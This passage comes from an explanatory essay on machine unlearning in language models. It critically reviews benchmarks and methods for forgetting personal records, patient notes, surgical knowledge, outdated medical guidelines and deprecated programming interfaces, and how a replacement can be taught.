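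The runner-up's report, *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), warns that membership inference and word-overlap scores aren't enough to show that unlearning worked. The team's privacy score of 0.05, for example, could mean that the attack ranked the texts almost perfectly or almost perfectly backwards, because forgotten texts can stand out by seeming either too familiar or too unfamiliar. The attack also used the Wikipedia biographies, so it didn't test the identifiers.

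Every email address had the form firstname_lastname@me.com, and the retain set contained about 200 more addresses like this. A model retrained without the forgotten people would probably have learned the pattern and guessed their addresses correctly. The perfect forgetting scores mean the unlearned model got all of them wrong, so it suppressed more than record deletion requires, as happened with the crossed sevens.

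The competition is a good test of whether an algorithm can remove a memorised record from among similar ones. It leaves out most of what makes a real request hard:

- The algorithm received the exact biographies, so nobody had to find out what the model knew or where it had learned it.
- As with TOFU's authors, the models had only just memorised these people in fine-tuning.
- The forget set covered everything about a person. No team had to remove someone's address and keep their profession.
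- The questions were direct, and only an exact match counted as remembering. A reply with nine of the ten digits of a phone number counted as forgetting.

Of the biographies it was meant to retain, the winners' model reproduced the invented ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.995, but scored only 0.556 on the real ones from Wikipedia.

### Forgetting patients

Real medical records overlap much more than random phone numbers do. *AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,820 patient notes from published case reports. A language model wrote eight questions about each note, 70,560 in all. Half ask for a stated fact, and half require combining several findings. Davoudi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the notes and on six questions per patient, and kept the other two for testing.

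The first test was to make the model forget randomly chosen patients. RMU and SimNPO hardly worked, scoring below 0.15 out of 1 for forgetting. KL-Min scored above 0.9, but its model mostly repeated the same tokens and was useless for other patients too. Gradient difference seemed to balance forgetting with usefulness for other patients when the forget set was small. With the smallest set, though, its answers contained as many of the forgotten patients' disease terms as RMU's did.

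Davoudi and colleagues conclude that models forget the questions used in unlearning but not the notes behind them, because new questions still drew out the information. This is plausible, but RMU and SimNPO barely suppressed answers to the original questions either, so the results from those two methods are weak evidence for it.

The results changed when the forgotten patients all had the same disease, cancer. As the forget set grew from 5 to 25 per cent of all patients, RMU's forgetting score rose from below 0.2 to about 0.6. Usefulness fell from about 0.83 to 0.37 for the remaining cancer patients but stayed above 0.9 for patients with other diseases.

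Those percentages don't show that the largest forget set held 2,205 of the 2,669 cancer patients, leaving only 464. The damage to the other 464 is collateral loss if the request was to delete 2,205 records, but it is what the requester wanted if the request was to forget everything the model had learned from cancer patients. As with the photographs of boys and girls, we can't tell from the forget set alone which request was made.

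AMNESIA also provides little evidence about identifiers, even though privacy is one of its motivations. The notes had no identifying details, and the instructions for writing questions ruled out names, ages and other personal information. Someone who withdraws consent mainly wants to break the link between their name and their illness, and this model never had that link.

### Forgetting a specialty

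Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Dual-Strategy Unlearning for Biomedical and Healthcare Intelligence*, tried to remove knowledge of surgery from a 3-billion-parameter model while keeping its other medical knowledge. The forget set was the 782 questions labelled "surgery" in a collection of 4,183 medical exam questions. Their method sorts knowledge into four levels: basic biomedical, general clinical, specialty-specific and surgical. The levels control how strongly the update preserves or disrupts each part of the model.

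The protection works on gradients. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the loss on surgical questions and $g_r$ the gradient on the others. Before applying gradient ascent, the method removes some of the overlap between them:

$$g_f - \alpha\,\frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_f = (3, 4)$ and $g_r = (1, 0)$, so the other questions depend only on the first weight. At the basic level, $\alpha$ is 1 and the update becomes $(0, 4)$, which does not change the first weight. At the surgical level, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the update is $(2.4, 4)$. Another set of multipliers, from 0.1 for basic vocabulary to 1 for surgical terms, adjusts how much each token counts.

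The paper reports 82.7 per cent forgetting and 88.5 per cent preservation. The forgetting rate is 100 minus the model's accuracy on surgical questions, which fell from 89.2 to 17.3 per cent. But the questions have four options, so a model with no knowledge of surgery should score about 25 per cent by guessing. A score clearly below that means the model is either avoiding the right answers, which requires some knowledge of them, or failing to give valid answers. The retrained model scored even lower, at 8.8 per cent, although retraining it on other exam questions couldn't have erased the surgical knowledge it already had.

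Other figures in the paper don't fit together either:

- The abstract says the method changes 0.1 per cent of the parameters, and the conclusion says 3.1. The parameter counts support 0.1, which is simply the size of the low-rank adapter.
- The paper combines forgetting and preservation in a harmonic mean and reports 0.847 for its method and 0.782 for retraining. Its own formula gives 0.855 and 0.851, so the advantage nearly disappears.
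- The model's loss on surgical terms fell from 2.1 to 0.3 during unlearning. A falling loss normally means that a model is getting better at predicting those terms.

The hierarchy may still be useful, since removing it lowered preservation from 88.5 to 83.1 per cent and forgetting from 82.7 to 79.3 per cent. But the headline numbers are poor evidence that the model lost its surgical knowledge.

### Superseded guidelines

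Both medical papers mention outdated knowledge as a reason for unlearning, but neither tests this use. A label such as "surgery" can't separate last year's surgical guideline from this year's. A guideline also differs from one patient's note because thousands of articles repeat its advice. The hospital's request is also narrower than those in either paper, since the hospital wants to keep the warning about its migraine infusion.

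No published study seems to have made a model forget a superseded guideline and then tested its advice. In related work, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested whether models hold outdated medical knowledge. For *Facts Fade Fast*, they collected 512 medical questions on which systematic reviews had changed their verdict. They asked eight models, all released before February 2025, to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. Between 32 and 41 per cent of answers matched the outdated verdict.

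Random guessing among three labels would match the outdated verdict a third of the time, so that result is less alarming than it sounds. Their search of one model's training text is more informative. The text mentioned older reviews more often than recent ones, presumably because the older ones had had longer to spread. In 237 of the 512 cases, the outdated verdict was that there wasn't enough evidence. In those cases, a model has no old practice to forget and only needs to learn the new finding.

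Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, put the new guidance in the prompt, next to the old recommendation. Their benchmark has 1,709 changes to clinical guidelines. Another language model judged whether each answer recognised the change and whether the answer fully incorporated it. The best of 14 models recognised 98.0 per cent of changes but fully incorporated only 77.9 per cent.

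Zeng and colleagues studied one small model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. It fully incorporated 72.0 per cent of changes that removed a recommendation, but only 41.1 per cent of those that replaced one. Overall, 41.5 per cent of its answers fell short, but only 5.9 per cent of all answers kept outdated content. Outdated advice therefore explains at most about one failure in seven, and some of it may have come from the prompt rather than the weights. Most of the other failures were errors such as leaving out a condition or misstating the strength of a recommendation, which forgetting the old guideline wouldn't fix.

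### Deprecated programming interfaces

Of the cases tested, outdated code is the most similar to a withdrawn treatment. Software libraries give programmers ready-made functions, called interfaces or APIs. When the maintainers deprecate one, they tell programmers to switch to a replacement because the old one may stop working. For example, in the machine-learning library PyTorch, `torch.linalg.norm` replaced `torch.norm`. Models trained on years of public code still suggest the old versions.

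*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* builds its forget data from what each model actually writes:

1. Starting from 145 pairs of old and current interfaces in eight Python libraries, the researchers searched public code for functions that call the current one. They found 65,596 and cut each off just before the call.
2. They had the model complete the code five times, and kept the example only if at least one completion used the old interface.
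3. Half of these examples became the forget set. The other half, which mostly cover the same interfaces in different code, were for testing.
4. For the retain set, they took the model's own completions of the same code and chose one with the non-deprecated interface it used most often.

This procedure would suit many concept requests, because it needs no access to the training data and avoids work on behaviour the model never shows. However, it depends on a reliable list of what is outdated and a simple way to spot it.

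The researchers tested eight unlearning methods on three code models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. The table gives averages over the three models for code outside the forget set. The first two columns show the percentage of completions that contained the old or the current interface, and the last shows the percentage of problems the models solved on HumanEval, a general programming test. AdaLoRA-L is a model-editing method that trains the model to write the current interface.

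| Method | Old interface | Current interface | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 30.8 | 17.1 | 47.0 |
| Random labels | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| SimNPO | 3.7 | 7.8 | 38.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.8 | 12.3 | 42.9 |
| NPO | 13.7 | 23.8 | 48.2 |
| Gradient difference | 3.7 | 23.5 | 46.8 |
| AdaLoRA-L (editing) | 0.5 | 66.4 | 3.9 |

Gradient difference did best overall, nearly eliminating the old interfaces without making the models worse at programming. But the models then used the current interface in fewer than a quarter of completions, and at least 73 per cent contained neither. Some of these may be valid alternatives, since the same task can be coded in different ways. For instance, a program can check whether a robot has put an object in the right place by calculating a distance or by comparing coordinates one by one. Nobody ran the completed code, however, so it is unclear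 how many of these alternatives would work.

The rise from 17.1 to 23.5 per cent may not mean that the models learned anything about the current interfaces. If the share lost by the old interface had spread over everything else the models wrote, in proportion to how often they wrote it before, the current interface would have reached about 24 per cent. The same redistribution brings forgotten facts back as paraphrases, but here it helps by making the current interface more common. These figures are averages, and one model, Qwen2.5-Coder, gained more than proportional spreading would predict, while the other two gained less.

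The results for individual libraries also suggest that forgetting an outdated interface leads a model to switch to the current one only if it already knew the current one and used it fairly often. Before unlearning, Qwen2.5-Coder used the current interface in 34 per cent of completions for TensorFlow but only 4 per cent for SciPy. After unlearning with gradient difference, it did so in 55 per cent for TensorFlow and 6 per cent for SciPy.

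The models had more trouble forgetting interfaces that were still current when their training data ended. After gradient difference, StarCoder2 still used these in 16.0 per cent of completions, compared with 3.5 per cent for interfaces that were already deprecated. It used their replacements in only 2.3 per cent. DeepSeek-Coder used the replacements for the newly deprecated interfaces almost as often as those for the older ones. The comparison rests on just three interfaces for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder.

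### Teaching the replacement

If the model doesn't already favour the new practice, it needs to be trained on it. An early method, *Forgetting before Learning* (2023), subtracted a task vector for the old knowledge and then trained the model on the new knowledge. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, considers this kind of subtraction unsuitable for individual facts.

Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, combine the stages. Their method, CURE, adds a second loss to an ordinary unlearning loss. Each training example has one piece of unfinished code and two ways to continue it, one with the old interface and one with the new. If $a_{\text{new}}$ and $a_{\text{old}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the two continuations, the added loss is

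$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \sigma(a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the averages are −0.5 for the new code and −0.2 for the old, the loss is 0.85. If training changes them to −0.2 and −1.2, it falls to 0.31.

The difference was large for StarCoder2. These figures are percentages of completions for code in the forget set, and PROD is an unlearning method that moves probability away from the old interface's tokens:

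| Training | Old interface | Correct replacement | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 7.2 | 35.4 |
| PROD alone | 11.7 | 18.6 | 69.7 |
| PROD with CURE's added loss | 4.2 | 51.6 | 44.2 |

Teaching the replacement also made the forgetting more thorough, and the model did slightly better on HumanEval than with PROD alone. Since these examples come from the forget set, they don't show how well the model would choose replacements in new code. Tran and colleagues compared CURE only with suppression, so teaching the new interface might have been enough by itself.

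A medical study offers some support for teaching new knowledge without a separate unlearning step. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) found current cancer recommendations that a 4-billion-parameter model rejected, and asked the model what it would recommend instead. They then trained it on patient cases that contrast the current recommendation with the model's answer.

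The best version of this training used exam questions in which several cases share one list of possible answers. It raised accuracy on a new test of cancer staging from 57.6 to 64.8 per cent, and slightly raised the score on a broader test of conversations with clinicians, from 0.247 to 0.263. Two model-editing methods cut that broader score to 0.10 or below, much as editing ruined the code models.

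Huang and colleagues also used an older exam whose lung cancer answers they describe as largely outdated. The updated model's score on those questions fell from 32.7 to 23.2 per cent, while its score on liver cancer, where the guideline hadn't changed, rose from 63.1 to 82.1 per cent. The simplest explanation is that new advice displaced the old, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 80 per cent on the same lung cancer questions, which counts against it. Either those models hold a lot of outdated guidance, or the answers are less outdated than Huang and colleagues suggest.

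The hospital's infusion, unlike a phone number, has a replacement that the model should learn. The model probably knows other migraine treatments already, and suppressing the infusion might be enough to make it recommend them, as it was with TensorFlow. But if doctors discovered the heart damage after the model's training ended, unlearning alone won't make the model warn about it. The pharmacist could supply both the replacement and the warning in CURE's format, by pairing each old answer with one that names the current treatment and explains why the hospital withdrew the infusion.
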